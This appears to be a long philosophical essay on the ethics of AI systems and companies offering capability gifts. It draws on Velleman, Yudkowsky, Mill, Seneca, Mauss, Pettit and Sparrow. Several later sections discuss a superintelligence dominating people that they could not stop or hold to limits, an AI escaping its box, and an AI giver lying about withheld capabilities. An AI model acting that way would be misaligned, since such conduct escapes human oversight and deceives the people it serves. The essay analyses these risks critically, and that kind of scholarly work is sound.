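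Velleman argues that an offer can harm people by taking away what they had by default. If you invite me to dinner, I can come or refuse, but I can no longer just be absent, as I am on every other night. This hardly matters for a dinner, but he thinks it matters a great deal when a hospital offers a patient the option of euthanasia. He assumes that patients never make mistakes, so nobody dies who would be better off alive. Before the offer, the patient's survival is a fact that everyone has to cope with. Afterwards, others can see it as her choice and expect her to justify it. Her family may be exhausted and short of money, and even if they say nothing, she can guess that they see the case for her death. If she cannot explain why she wants to go on living, she may lose their respect and company, which could be most of what makes her life worth living. She might then be right to accept, although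 she would have been best off if nobody had asked. Stith (2011), in *Anti-Choice*, likewise argues that caregivers may become upset with a dying person who refuses.

Offering people the brain change that raises intelligence could harm them by making them justify a refusal. A woman who is content with her mind does not have to defend it today. If a company offered everyone the change for free, her employer and her children could ask why she had turned it down. Annegarn makes this argument about parents and genetic enhancement. Before the technology exists, parents need no reason for having an unenhanced child. Once clinics offer it, parents are responsible for the child's genes whichever way they decide, and some will accept only to escape the pressure. He compares them to athletes who would rather not take steroids but must compete against people who do.

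When an offer harms people in this way, they can't avoid the harm by refusing. A person who refuses has already lost the default, and choosing well only limits her losses. Asking people beforehand whether they want the offer doesn't solve the problem, as Velleman notes, because the question has much the same effect as the offer. Only the giver, or someone who can stop the giver, can prevent the harm.

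How often this happens is a separate question. A post on the BMJ's blog argues that the option of assisted dying can benefit people who never use it, because it frees them from the fear of being trapped and makes their decision to live more fully their own. The harm and the benefit are both plausible, and they may occur in different patients on the same ward. Velleman also accepts that some harmful options are unavoidable. People have a right to refuse medical treatment, which in practice gives some of them the option to die, and he would not take that right away to spare them the choice.

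Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, objects to generalizing from Dworkin's examples, each of which describes one person who is worse off for a while. Over a lifetime, options let people change their minds, find out what they like and learn from others who chose differently. The claim that too many options overwhelm people has weak support, since a review of 50 studies found an average effect of almost zero. Schmidt advises regulating the particular options that do damage and leaving choice in general alone. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, more cautiously holds that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with eagerly welcoming new technology.

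For most capability gifts, the harm of being asked is small. People with a fatal disease don't need to be protected from the offer of a cure, because there was nothing good about having the disease without choosing it. The argument for withholding an offer applies best to gifts that would make people justify something they never had to justify before, such as their intelligence, their children's genes or being alive.

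### Yudkowsky's "Devil's Offers"

Unlike Velleman, who assumes that people choose perfectly, Yudkowsky assumes in *Devil's Offers* (2008) that they make mistakes. His example comes from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines called Sophotechs give adults whatever they ask for, as long as it harms nobody else. When a young man comes of age, his father warns him that he will now be able to edit his own mind. He could delete his judgement or his free will in one rash moment, and the law would then forbid anyone to cure him by force.

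Yudkowsky's first premise is that human choice is fragile. Decades of psychology experiments have documented the mental shortcuts people use and the errors that follow, and people also misjudge how reliable their own decisions are. He knows someone who is afraid of flying and drives across the country instead, because being at the wheel reassures him, although flying is much safer. Yudkowsky thinks people reassure themselves about the future in the same way, by telling themselves that they won't choose any of the dreadful things they might be offered. He used to believe that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options, and he now suspects that he believed it because it was easy to convince others of it.

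The second premise is that one lapse is enough when a temptation is always present. Someone with a 1% chance of giving in each year has a 63% chance of doing so within a century (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100), even though she would almost certainly resist in any single year. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that might escape from its box.

| Chance of a lapse each year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
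|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

To keep the risk over a century down to 1%, she would need to be a hundred times more reliable, with a yearly risk of one in 10,000. Facing several temptations at once would increase the danger. Ten offers, each with a 1% yearly risk, would raise her total risk to 63% within ten years. And if medicine from the same giver let her live for a thousand years, even a 0.1% yearly risk would be too high.

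These figures assume that everyone has the same chance of giving in each year and that this chance never changes. If half of all people never gave in and the other half had a 2% chance each year, the average chance in the first year would still be 1%, but only 43% of people would give in over a century. If instead everyone started at 1% and the chance halved every ten years as the novelty wore off, about 18% would give in. A lapse also has to be permanent for the calculation to matter much. Many smokers, for example, fail to quit several times and then succeed. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against gifts that, once accepted, remove the wish or the ability to go back, such as a change to the brain that makes a person blissfully happy whatever her state.

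Yudkowsky's third premise is that giving people powers beyond their own does not always help them. People who work hard can build a spaceship and fly it to their deaths, and nobody thinks this makes the world unjust. The world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could do the same in an hour with string and cardboard. Yudkowsky sees a moral difference between forbidding people a power they have grown into, which takes something from them, and intervening from above to give them a dangerous power they aren't ready for. He places selling such powers in a market somewhere between the two.

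If all three premises are true, a kind giver would withhold some gifts, although the premises don't determine which ones. The first and third are hard to deny, since the third is only a "not always" claim. The second depends on the facts about each temptation, and a small yearly risk may be worth running if the benefit is large. In many countries, people accept a lifetime risk of roughly one in a hundred of dying in a car crash because cars are so useful.

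### Reaching dangerous powers by one's own effort

Yudkowsky suggests that people should have to acquire dangerous powers for themselves. Someone who wanted to edit her brain would have to learn enough neuroscience to do it herself. For more dangerous changes she would also have to do the engineering, and for the most dangerous ones, the science as well. He half-seriously suggests that a ruling superintelligence might ban textbooks in some fields. He hopes that by the time people are clever enough to harm themselves in this way, they will also know better than to do it.

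Readers of the essay raised good objections. One wrote that being able to recreate a power is not particularly strong evidence that someone will use it well. Another pointed out that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to repair it. Anaesthetists understand opioids better than almost anyone, but some still become addicted to them. A third said that people might need to boost their intelligence before they could master the neuroscience, in which case the rule would exclude them permanently.

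That last objection matters most to people who need help now. The rule is tolerable for luxuries, such as a drug that makes music sound better, but it is cruel when applied to treatments for illness. A man with severe depression cannot earn a doctorate in neuroscience first and then treat himself. The rule would also favour people who are already gifted, rich or healthy enough to study for twenty years.

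Much of the protection probably comes from the time that study takes rather than the knowledge. Someone who is still asking for a change after five years of study is unlikely to be acting on a whim. A giver could get that part of the benefit by requiring people to ask twice, a year apart, and could waive the delay for patients who can't wait.

### An AI system that withholds a gift

Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic. He would withhold the option of euthanasia because offering it harms people who choose well, and a doctor who avoids harming her patients isn't treating them like children. Yudkowsky's argument rests on a belief that people will choose badly, so the usual objections to paternalism apply to it.

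Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, gives three conditions. Someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will be good for that person. The first condition is hard to apply to an AI system that withholds a gift. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that his daughter can manage money and so leaves her share to another child, with instructions to spend it for her benefit. She had no legal claim to the money, so her father doesn't seem to have interfered with her liberty, though his motive was the same as a paternalist's.

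A giver that has never mentioned the brain change is in a similar position to the father. If someone asks whether such a change is possible and the giver says no, it has lied. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference, along with withholding information that a person has a right to have. The giver may therefore be free to refuse to make something without being free to deceive people about whether it could.

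Yudkowsky compares the limits that a benevolent superintelligence would set to gravity. Gravity stops people from floating off into space and dying, whether or not they want it to, and nobody calls it a tyrant. But unlike gravity, a system that withholds a cure could do otherwise. By Velleman's reasoning about patients, others may ask people to justify what they have chosen, so dying people would have every right to ask the system why it is withholding the cure.

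Yudkowsky also asks whether people would be wise to second-guess a superintelligence kind enough to care about them. They would have little reason to if they knew it was kind. He concedes that nobody should trust every agent that claims to be trustworthy, particularly one that still needs people's goodwill. A company that withholds a capability "for users' safety" may be sincere or may be keeping something valuable for itself, and outsiders can't tell which. One precaution would be for the company to give a confidential list of withheld capabilities to a body that answers to the recipients and could overrule the company. Publishing the list would be simpler, but if a capability harms people just by being on offer, publishing it would cause the harm the company was trying to prevent.

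### A state that forbids acceptance

John Stuart Mill's classic argument against forbidding adults to harm themselves, in *On Liberty* (1859), is that people who knowingly run a risk ought to be "only warned of the danger", unless they are unable to reflect properly. Mill would let the state require labels on poisons, because any buyer would want to know that a thing is poisonous. But he would not require every buyer to get a doctor's certificate, because that would be expensive and would sometimes prevent legitimate uses.

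John Stuart Mill's best-known example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a passer-by who shares no language with the man may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. A soft paternalist thinks the man must be free to cross if he does know. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows and still wants to cross.

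Mill's one large exception was that he would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to end it. Dworkin, in an earlier essay also titled *Paternalism*, finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill, one from good consequences and one from the value of free choice itself. He concludes that the first supports only a presumption against interference and that even the second allows some paternalism, such as preventing people from selling themselves into slavery.

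The philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the soft position in the most detail. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary enough. A choice is less voluntary if the person is under duress, is mistaken about a relevant fact, reasons badly, is too upset to think clearly or has not thought it over. The larger the possible harm and the harder it is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice must be. A person needs little reflection to eat a doubtful mushroom that might upset her stomach, but much more to eat one that might destroy her liver.

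Suppose an adult woman wants the irreversible brain change, and nobody knows how it will affect what she cares about. The effects on people who refuse it raise separate questions. Mill would tell her what is unknown and let her go ahead. He would have a reason to stop her only if the change threatened her ability to make choices at all. If it made her more intelligent, it might increase that ability, and Mill's argument against voluntary slavery would then count in favour of the change.

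Feinberg would let the state stop her temporarily to check how voluntary her decision is. It could ask whether she understands that the effects on her values are unknown, whether her employer has threatened to replace her, and whether she has just lost her husband. Because the change is permanent, the standard for voluntariness would be high. Not knowing the effects would not disqualify her alone, since volunteers in the first trial of a drug don't know its effects either. If her decision is voluntary enough, the state would have to let her accept the capability.

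Arneson points out that on Feinberg's view, the present self has authority over the future one. So if she regretted the brain change at sixty, that would not show that the state should have stopped her at thirty, nor would her gratitude justify having forced it on her. This view is useful here because the change itself might cause her later gladness.

The legal scholar Pope objects that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism until it covered restrictions that are really hard paternalism. If the standard for voluntariness rises with the harm, officials who dislike the brain change can raise it until no one qualifies, and still say that they respect voluntary choices. A test would be fair only if some applicants passed it. If a thousand well-informed people apply over ten years and officials reject them all, the state has banned the change and should defend the ban openly.

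Arneson defends hard paternalism. He thinks an absolute right against it is "fanaticism", because a tiny restriction can sometimes prevent an enormous loss. Seat belt laws are the obvious example. But officials know a lot about seat belts. To forbid an unexplained change to the brain for the woman's own good, they would have to know that it was bad for her, and they would know no more about it than she does. The case for hard paternalism is therefore weakest when the AI offering the change is far ahead of everyone. Their ignorance is a reason to delay the change while researchers study the first volunteers, but a soft paternalist can accept that too.

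Schmidt argues that restricting smoking can leave a person with more freedom over her whole life, because tobacco kills up to half of the people who smoke and shortens lives by ten to fifteen years. Both sides could use this argument. An addictive gift from an AI system might also leave a person with less freedom over her life. Most states would enforce a restriction on such gifts against the company that supplied them, but this would still be paternalism, because the people it protected would have agreed to take the risk.

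### Binding oneself in advance

A person can also restrict her own choices, as Schelling's buyer did against a seller, to protect herself from her future weakness. Under a "Werewolf Contract" in Wright's novel, a person appoints someone to keep her away, by force if necessary, from addictions and harmful changes to her mind. One reader of *Devil's Offers* argued that even if one moment of weakness is enough to ruin a person's life, she needs only one moment of strength to protect it with such a contract. Another replied that people in the novel can cancel the contract whenever they like, which would make it useless when they needed it.

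Cancelling can be made slow without being made impossible. Suppose a person has a weak moment about once a century, which is close to a 1% chance each year, and it lasts a day. If an irreversible change requires a second yes a month after the first, she would have to be weak on both days to make the change out of weakness. If such days fall at random, the chance of that over a century is about one in 36,500. A month's delay does little for someone whose weakness lasts for a year, as it can in depression. She would do better with a guardian she chose while she was well.

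Some evidence suggests that self-binding works against ordinary temptations. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass than those who did not, and the effect persisted in a surprise test after a year. The low take-up is a problem because people who most need protection may never sign up, and Yudkowsky's argument would then apply to everyone else.

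Self-binding is the least objectionable of the three kinds of restriction because the person has consented to it, but it can still go too far. Wright's wealthiest character, Orpheus, has permanently fixed his values, and a reader compares him to a crusader living in modern Rome. A contract that no one could ever cancel would be open to Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery.

### Evidence from cash, food and conditions

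Governments have long had to decide whether poor people can be trusted with money, and researchers can test their answers. *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (Evans and Popova, 2017) reviewed 19 studies of whether recipients spend cash transfers on alcohol and tobacco, and found that spending on these fell slightly on average, by 0.18 standard deviations. *Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2014) studied a Mexican programme that gave some villages boxes of food and others cash. Families given cash did not spend it on vices, and the food boxes did not improve health meaningfully more than cash did.

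These results count against the assumption that poor people waste what they receive, which is often the real reason for giving them goods instead of cash. They are weaker evidence about devil's offers, because nobody designs cash to be irresistible, and a family that wastes one payment can spend the next one well.

Conditions have more mixed effects. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) compared two kinds of payment to teenage girls and their families in the Zomba district of Malawi. The payments averaged about $10 a month for two years. Some girls got the money only if they attended school at least 80% of the time, and others got it regardless. Both kinds of payment kept girls in school, but the unconditional payments had 43% as much effect. Girls with the condition also did better in an English reading test.

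But unconditional payments did more to reduce marriage and pregnancy. By the end of the programme, girls who received them were 44% less likely to have married and 27% less likely to have become pregnant than girls who received nothing. Conditional payments produced no such reductions. The difference came entirely from girls who left school. Those with unconditional payments kept receiving money and could afford to put off marriage, while those with conditional payments lost the money just when they were most likely to marry. A follow-up study found that both effects faded soon after the payments stopped.

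A condition can thus work as intended and still take help away from the people who most need it. Whether the condition was right depends on how one weighs an extra term at school against a marriage at sixteen, and the designers made that judgement for the girls. Similarly, if a company gave people a tutor only if they practised for an hour a day, the most diligent would learn more, but those who were ill or had to work would lose their tutor.

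The United States is now testing a different restriction. Its main food benefit, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps around 42 million people and has long excluded alcohol and tobacco. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture allowed Nebraska to exclude soda and energy drinks as well. By the end of the year it had approved restrictions in 18 states, some of which also exclude sweets. The first restrictions took effect on 1 January 2026.

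These families can still buy soda with their own money, so the rule may change little for many of them. A family that spends $900 a month on food, $700 of it from the benefit, can buy $30 of soda with the other $200. The rule affects only families with almost no other money, who also have the fewest pleasures. Some supporters argue that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for soda, which is not a paternalistic reason.

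Restrictions may work better when combined with incentives. In a trial in Minnesota, Harnack and colleagues (2016) gave 279 low-income adults a food benefit under different rules. People who had both a ban on buying sugary drinks and sweets and a bonus for buying fruit and vegetables ate less and had better diets than people who had neither. The ban or the bonus alone had a smaller effect.

### What developers tell their models

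Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to respect people's choices, including ones that Claude would not make. If an adult wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards her autonomy, a position close to Mill's.

The constitution's test for reliance is whether people would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then supply it. If they have said that they want to improve their skills, Claude should help them do that. When people come for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

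In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on emotional reliance to the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. Under that section, a model may be pleasant company but should not weaken a person's interest in other people or ability to keep up with them. In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users under 18 that put safety ahead of other goals, including the freedom it gives adults. Mill also limited his harm principle to adults.

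In Dworkin's terms, a model that follows these rules is at most a weak paternalist, because it may question the means people choose but not their ends. It still has to guess what each person would endorse, often from a few lines of text. Sharma and colleagues found that users' ratings are a poor guide to this. The companies also profit when people use their models more, so they have a reason to overestimate what people would endorse.

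The rules mostly concern what a model should do when someone asks it for help, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about unrequested offers. A chatbot that helps a man with a difficult letter to his wife is answering a request. If it then offers to write all his future letters to her, it creates a standing temptation that it could easily have avoided by waiting for him to ask.

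## Debt to the giver and subjection to its power

A gift can change the recipient's relationship with the giver even if it works perfectly and tempts nobody. People who accept a favour usually feel indebted, and if they need the favour to continue, they also have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever could end it.

### Seneca on whom to accept from

The Roman philosopher Seneca, in *On Benefits*, written around 60 CE, advises people to choose a benefactor more carefully than a moneylender, because a borrower is free of the lender once the loan is repaid, while someone who accepts a favour ought to return more than they received. Even then the two remain connected, because the returned favour calls for another. Seneca thinks nothing makes a decent person more wretched than a duty to love someone they dislike. He praises Julius Graecinus, who was collecting money from friends to put on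 public games but turned down a large sum from a man of bad character. When people blamed him, Graecinus asked why he should take a present from someone he would not drink with.

This advice assumes that people can safely say no. Seneca also considers a cruel tyrant who would take offence if anyone refused his presents. He says a person who accepts out of fear is obeying an order, not receiving a gift, and owes nothing even if the tyrant saved his life. So before people ask what they owe a powerful giver, they should ask what would have happened if they had declined. If a ministry offered towns a free AI system and then cut the budget of every town that said no, the towns that accepted would owe the ministry no gratitude.

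Seneca writes that if he were a captive and a thoroughly wicked man offered to pay his ransom, he would take the money to save his life, but only as a loan. He would repay it and help the man if the man were ever in danger, but would not become his friend. A government could do much the same by paying the market price for a system that a company offers for free, so that the company could not later expect a favour.

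King Archelaus of Macedonia invited Socrates to his court, and Socrates reportedly declined because he could never repay what the king would give him. Seneca doesn't believe this was the reason, because Socrates could easily have repaid the king by teaching him. Archelaus was so ignorant of nature that he shut up his palace during an eclipse, and Socrates could have told him that the moon had only passed in front of the sun. Seneca thinks Socrates really objected to the king's power. He was afraid that the king would force things on him, and he didn't want to become a slave by choice. On Seneca's account, Socrates joked about debt because a blunt refusal would have angered the king.

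### Mauss on the duty to repay

In *The Gift*, first published in 1925, the French sociologist Mauss (2002) argued that gifts are voluntary in theory but that custom obliges people to give, accept and repay them. His most extreme example is the potlatch, a feast at which chiefs on the northwest coast of North America gave away huge amounts of property. A chief who gave nothing lost rank. A guest who refused a gift showed that he was afraid of having to repay it, although among the Kwakiutl a chief of very high standing could refuse if he then held a feast himself. People repaid gifts with interest, generally at 30% to 100% a year. If interest compounded at 30%, a gift of 100 blankets would become a debt of almost 1,400 in ten years. Among some of these peoples, a man who could not repay became a slave.

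Mauss thought that modern people still feel some of this, since an unreturned gift makes the recipient inferior and charity wounds those who accept it. He also quotes an Indian epic in which seven seers, starving in a famine, refuse golden figs from a king because royal gifts taste of honey at first but turn to poison. Mauss finds the scene slightly comic because the Brahmins, the priestly caste, lived on gifts. They refused them on principle, then drew up long lists of exceptions that allowed them to accept anything in a famine.

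The potlatch is a poor model for most capability gifts, because the chiefs were rivals who gave in public and expected to be able to reciprocate. A child who gets a free vaccine doesn't become the manufacturer's servant. But the anthropologist Mary Douglas writes in her foreword to Mauss's book that new staff at a charitable foundation where she once worked soon learned that recipients do not like the giver. She blames givers who won't accept anything in return, because their refusal keeps them out of any mutual relationship.

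### Whether people can owe a giver that needs nothing

A superintelligence might have no use for anything people could offer it. The closest case Seneca discusses is the gods, who lack nothing, and he thinks people can repay them simply by being grateful. He might not think people owed an AI system even that. He describes a lion in the arena that recognised its former keeper and protected him from the other animals. In Seneca's view, the lion did the man no favour, because it had no kind intention. Whether an AI system can have kind intentions is disputed, but on Seneca's view people would owe it gratitude at most.

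A giver that needs nothing may still leave recipients feeling inferior. According to Mauss, some chiefs at the potlatch humiliated their rivals by burning thousands of blankets and throwing valuable copper into the sea, to avoid any hint that they wanted something back. Recipients eventually become the giver's equals again by repaying, so those who can't repay may never regain that equality.

The debt is more of a practical problem if a company provides the AI, because companies need customers, permits and friendly regulators. Suppose a country's tax office runs on a company's free system, and the company then breaks the country's privacy law. The minister may hesitate to fine the company, even though she owes it nothing under any contract. An explicit price would be safer, because everyone could see when the country had paid it.

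Recipients can also dispute how much they owe. Julius Caesar spared Brutus, who had fought against him in a civil war. Seneca thinks Brutus was right to accept his life but did not have to treat Caesar as a father, because Caesar had done wrong to gain the power to spare him. People could say something similar to a company that trained its model on their books without asking. Mauss points out that societies like to regard inventions as partly the work of the collective mind, which is why they give inventors' heirs only limited rights. That view is even more plausible for a model that learned from the writing of millions of people.

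Debt alone is a weak reason to refuse an offered capability, because people can pay for it, give thanks or argue that they owe little. None of these responses protects them from the giver's power.

### Freedom under a kind master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Pettit (2024) argues that people are free only if nobody dominates them. Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. He takes the idea from the Romans, who held that a slave with a kindly master is still a slave. His modern examples include an employer who can fire people for any reason. Even if the employer is gentle, the workers can do as they like only while the employer remains well disposed.

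Pettit compares this view with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. For Hobbes, people are unfree only when an obstacle prevents them from doing what they want. Berlin thought that they must also be free to do things they don't want to do, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. He compared options to doors, all of which must be open. Pettit adds that nobody should have the power to shut them.

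The difference is clear when a company's AI system runs the only clinic in a town and a patient there wants a particular treatment.

| What the company does | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the treatment she wants unavailable | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Penalises her for choosing it | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Makes a treatment she does not want unavailable | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
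| Does none of this, but could at any time | Free | Free | Unfree |

Domination can begin after people accept an offer, if they come to need something that the giver can take away. Making the offer does not in itself dominate them. Pettit notes that an offer people can reject adds an option and leaves the old ones in place, whereas one they can't reject reduces their freedom, however welcome it is. Velleman showed that even an offer people can reject may harm them in other ways.

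Domination and dependence can occur separately. A supplier who could cut off the diabetic's free insulin at will dominates him, even though he isn't dependent on it in the strict sense. The farmer who sold her oxen depends on the borrowed tractor, but its owner doesn't dominate her if she has a ten-year lease that a court will enforce.

A giver can control people by threatening to withdraw something they need. The diabetic would do almost anything the supplier asked, whereas few listeners would obey a company's orders to keep its free music, though they would be annoyed to lose it. A giver might object that ending a favour isn't interference, since it only returns people to where they were, but that is a fair reply only when the gift is a luxury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes the same problem among people who cannot meet their basic needs and come to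 depend on the whims of charity.

Some philosophers object that Pettit's idea is just an obscure way of saying that people want to be safe from interference. If so, an AI system that people knew would never interfere would take no freedom from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slave who learns his master's moods so well that the master hardly ever troubles him. The slave is safer, but most people would hesitate to call him freer. The example is convincing partly because he has to keep watching his master. If he knew for certain that his master would never interfere, he could stop watching, and people who care only about interference would have no objection left. Recipients of capability gifts will seldom have that certainty, so in practice both Pettit's supporters and his critics have reason to worry about a giver's power.

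### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to explain why even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. His argument has five premises:

1. People may build a superintelligence.
2. It could interfere in their choices, and they would be unable to stop it.
3. Anyone who can interfere in other people's choices without regard to their interests dominates them, even if they never do it.
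4. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold it must justify it to the people it affects, and people must be able to check it if they are not convinced.
5. The loss of freedom under domination is bad enough to be a strong reason not to build the dominating power.

It follows that people should not build a superintelligence, even a friendly one. Sparrow argues that a system that interfered with people only for their own good would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. He sees some merit in a system that asks people what they want and then does it, as a government department carries out the decisions of a parliament, but people would still need a way to stop it if it ignored them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

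Sparrow argues that even if its makers guaranteed that the system would never want to harm people, it still could if it wanted to. He would accept only a system designed so that it could never want to harm them. He is unsure whether such a system would really be an agent, and he doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If they did, they would also fix its idea of their interests, which might come to differ from what they actually wanted.

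Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to detect domination. He checks whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow thinks nobody could do this with a superintelligence. People would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

### Refusing gifts from a power that remains

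Sparrow argues against building the giver, but this doesn't show that people should refuse its gifts once it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a colony that is subject to imperial rulers even though they mostly leave it alone. In 1769 Joseph Priestley wrote of the American colonies that a power able to make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last. Sending back every present from London would not have made the colonists freer. If a superintelligence could do whatever it liked to people, those who refused its cure for cancer would still be under its power and would go without the cure.

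The weaker the giver is, the more difference refusing makes. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it is for the powerful party to interfere. A company with no role in a country's administration would find it hard to interfere with benefits there, but once the country accepts its free system, the company could do so by changing a setting. The country can prevent this by refusing the system or by keeping control of the settings.

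The premise that people could not stop a superintelligence also deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Sparrow calls it an "article of faith" among people who write about the subject, and he adopts it without argument. A prisoner may be much cleverer than the guards and still be unable to leave. A very intelligent system's power depends partly on what people have connected it to, and accepting the wrong gifts would connect it to a great deal.

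Some gifts would reduce the giver's power. For example, a superintelligence might offer people a reliable way to detect its lies or switch it off. If they could verify that the method worked, refusing it would leave them more exposed to the system's power than accepting it. An enhancement that made people as capable as the system would reduce its power over them even further, but people without the enhancement might then be subject to both the system and the enhanced people.

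### Limits on the giver

The mere ability to interfere doesn't make people unfree. Otherwise nobody would be free, since any hundred neighbours acting together could overpower a person. Most people aren't at their neighbours' mercy, because the neighbours know the police would come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people who want freedom from domination should reduce a master's power rather than try to make him kinder. They can do this by restricting what he can do or by making his subjects less dependent on him.

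Both approaches can work against a company. Besides asking for notice before a service ends, a country could require the company to let officials appeal against changes and to deposit a working copy of its software with someone independent. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her the key tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A company would be in much the same position if it could refuse a service only under rules its recipients had set.

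Some philosophers think power stops being arbitrary once effective, publicly known rules control it. Others say the people it affects must control it, directly or indirectly. A company that kept strictly to published terms would meet the first standard but not the second if the recipients had no say in the terms. For a small country, the practical problem is enforcing the terms. Its courts may be unable to compel a company on another continent, and the company's home government may order it to break the contract.

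No court could hold a superintelligence to a contract if the system could defeat anyone who tried to enforce it. Technical limits would have to constrain the system instead, and they would have to withstand a system better at finding weaknesses than the people who built them. If the limits held, Sparrow's second premise would be false and his conclusion would not follow. But someone would control the limits, and if that were the company, it would have all the power people had feared in the machine. Pettit raises the same problem about states, since any state strong enough to protect its citizens can also dominate them. Republicans answer that citizens must be able to contest what the state does, and the limits on an AI system would need similar oversight.

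### Trading freedom for benefits

Many people would give up some freedom for a large enough benefit. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, although he sees this as a threat, not a promise. A parent with a dying child might agree quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats freedom from domination as one of several goods that can conflict. For example, parents have a lot of arbitrary power over young children, but few people want to abolish families.

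But families also show that people can keep most of a benefit while reducing the power that comes with it. Laws that gave children rights against their parents made families better. People should therefore ask whether a benefit requires them to give up their freedom before they agree to do so. A cure doesn't require its maker to have any lasting power over the patients, but an AI system that runs a whole economy may well need some.

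The trade would also be unenforceable. Someone who sells a house can sue if the buyer doesn't pay, but people who gave a superintelligence complete power over themselves in return for health and wealth would have no way to make it keep its side, and they would have to hand over the power first. How good the trade is depends entirely on how much they can trust the system, and they would need to know that beforehand.

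Nobody can make this trade only for themselves. A patient who accepts a drug takes its risks herself, but a country or company that accepted a superintelligence's rule would subject everyone else to it, including people who would rather have stayed poor and independent.

### Gifts that people can hold alone

Whether a gift adds to the giver's power depends largely on what happens after the handover. Some gifts become the recipients' own, to use, understand and repair without help. Others work only as long as the giver allows, or can change after people accept them.

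| Gift | Can people use it without the giver? | Do they understand it well enough to repair or adapt it? | Can the giver change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published proof with an explanation | Yes | Yes | No |
| A published proof that only a computer can follow | Yes | No | No |
| A drug whose recipe local factories can follow | Yes | Partly | No |
| A drug that arrives monthly, with a secret recipe | Until the stock runs out | No | Yes |
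| An AI model on the recipients' own computers | Yes | Partly | Only if they install updates |
| An AI model that runs on the company's computers | No | No | Yes |
| A brain implant that takes updates from the giver | Perhaps | No | Yes |

A giver that supplies a drug every month can raise the price, demand a change in the law or cut off a region that has annoyed it. It can do none of this once local factories can make the drug, even if their version is chemically identical. The aid cuts of 2025 were so damaging partly because so much of the help had to be supplied continually.

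Owning a capability without understanding it gives less protection than it seems to. A country that keeps a copy of an AI model on its own computers doesn't have to fear that the company that made it will switch it off. But if the model starts making mistakes that nobody in the country can explain, the country will have to ask the company for help. Understanding matters most for gifts that have to keep adapting. Unlike a theorem, which stays true, an automated tax office has to change whenever the law does.

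Independence also has drawbacks. A company that can't change its software remotely can't fix a dangerous flaw remotely either, and recipients who run a system themselves have to pay for computers and staff. As a sensible compromise, the company could offer updates, and recipients could test them, decide when to install them and keep the old version in case an update causes problems. Small countries that can't afford this alone could share the work with their neighbours.

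This would not protect people from a superintelligence that could take back what they owned. But it gives people a reason to judge each gift separately, even from the same giver, when that giver is a company or an AI system they can still control. If a company offered a country a recipe for a cure and a tax system that ran on the company's computers, the country could take the recipe and ask for a copy of the tax system that it could run itself. If the company refused, the country would have a good reason to keep its old tax office.

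## Gifts that cannot be undone and the value of waiting

A country that has kept its old tax office can go back to it if a free replacement disappoints, but some gifts cannot be undone. Patients cannot reverse a treatment once they have passed the genetic changes on to their children, and nobody can recall modified mosquitoes that have spread across a continent. When a gift might produce lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse, people can have good reason to wait, even if they expect the gift to do more good than harm.

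### What waiting is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Economists first worked out the idea for wild land. Once a company has flooded a valley for a dam, nobody can get the valley back, but the company can still flood an untouched valley ten years from now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a planner who only compares the average benefits of building and preserving will build too often, because the planner will know more in ten years but can use that knowledge only if the valley is still there. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year. It holds even for planners who care only about the average outcome.

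The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives three conditions for this kind of value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. People must be uncertain, the step must be irreversible, and they must have a chance to learn more before taking it.

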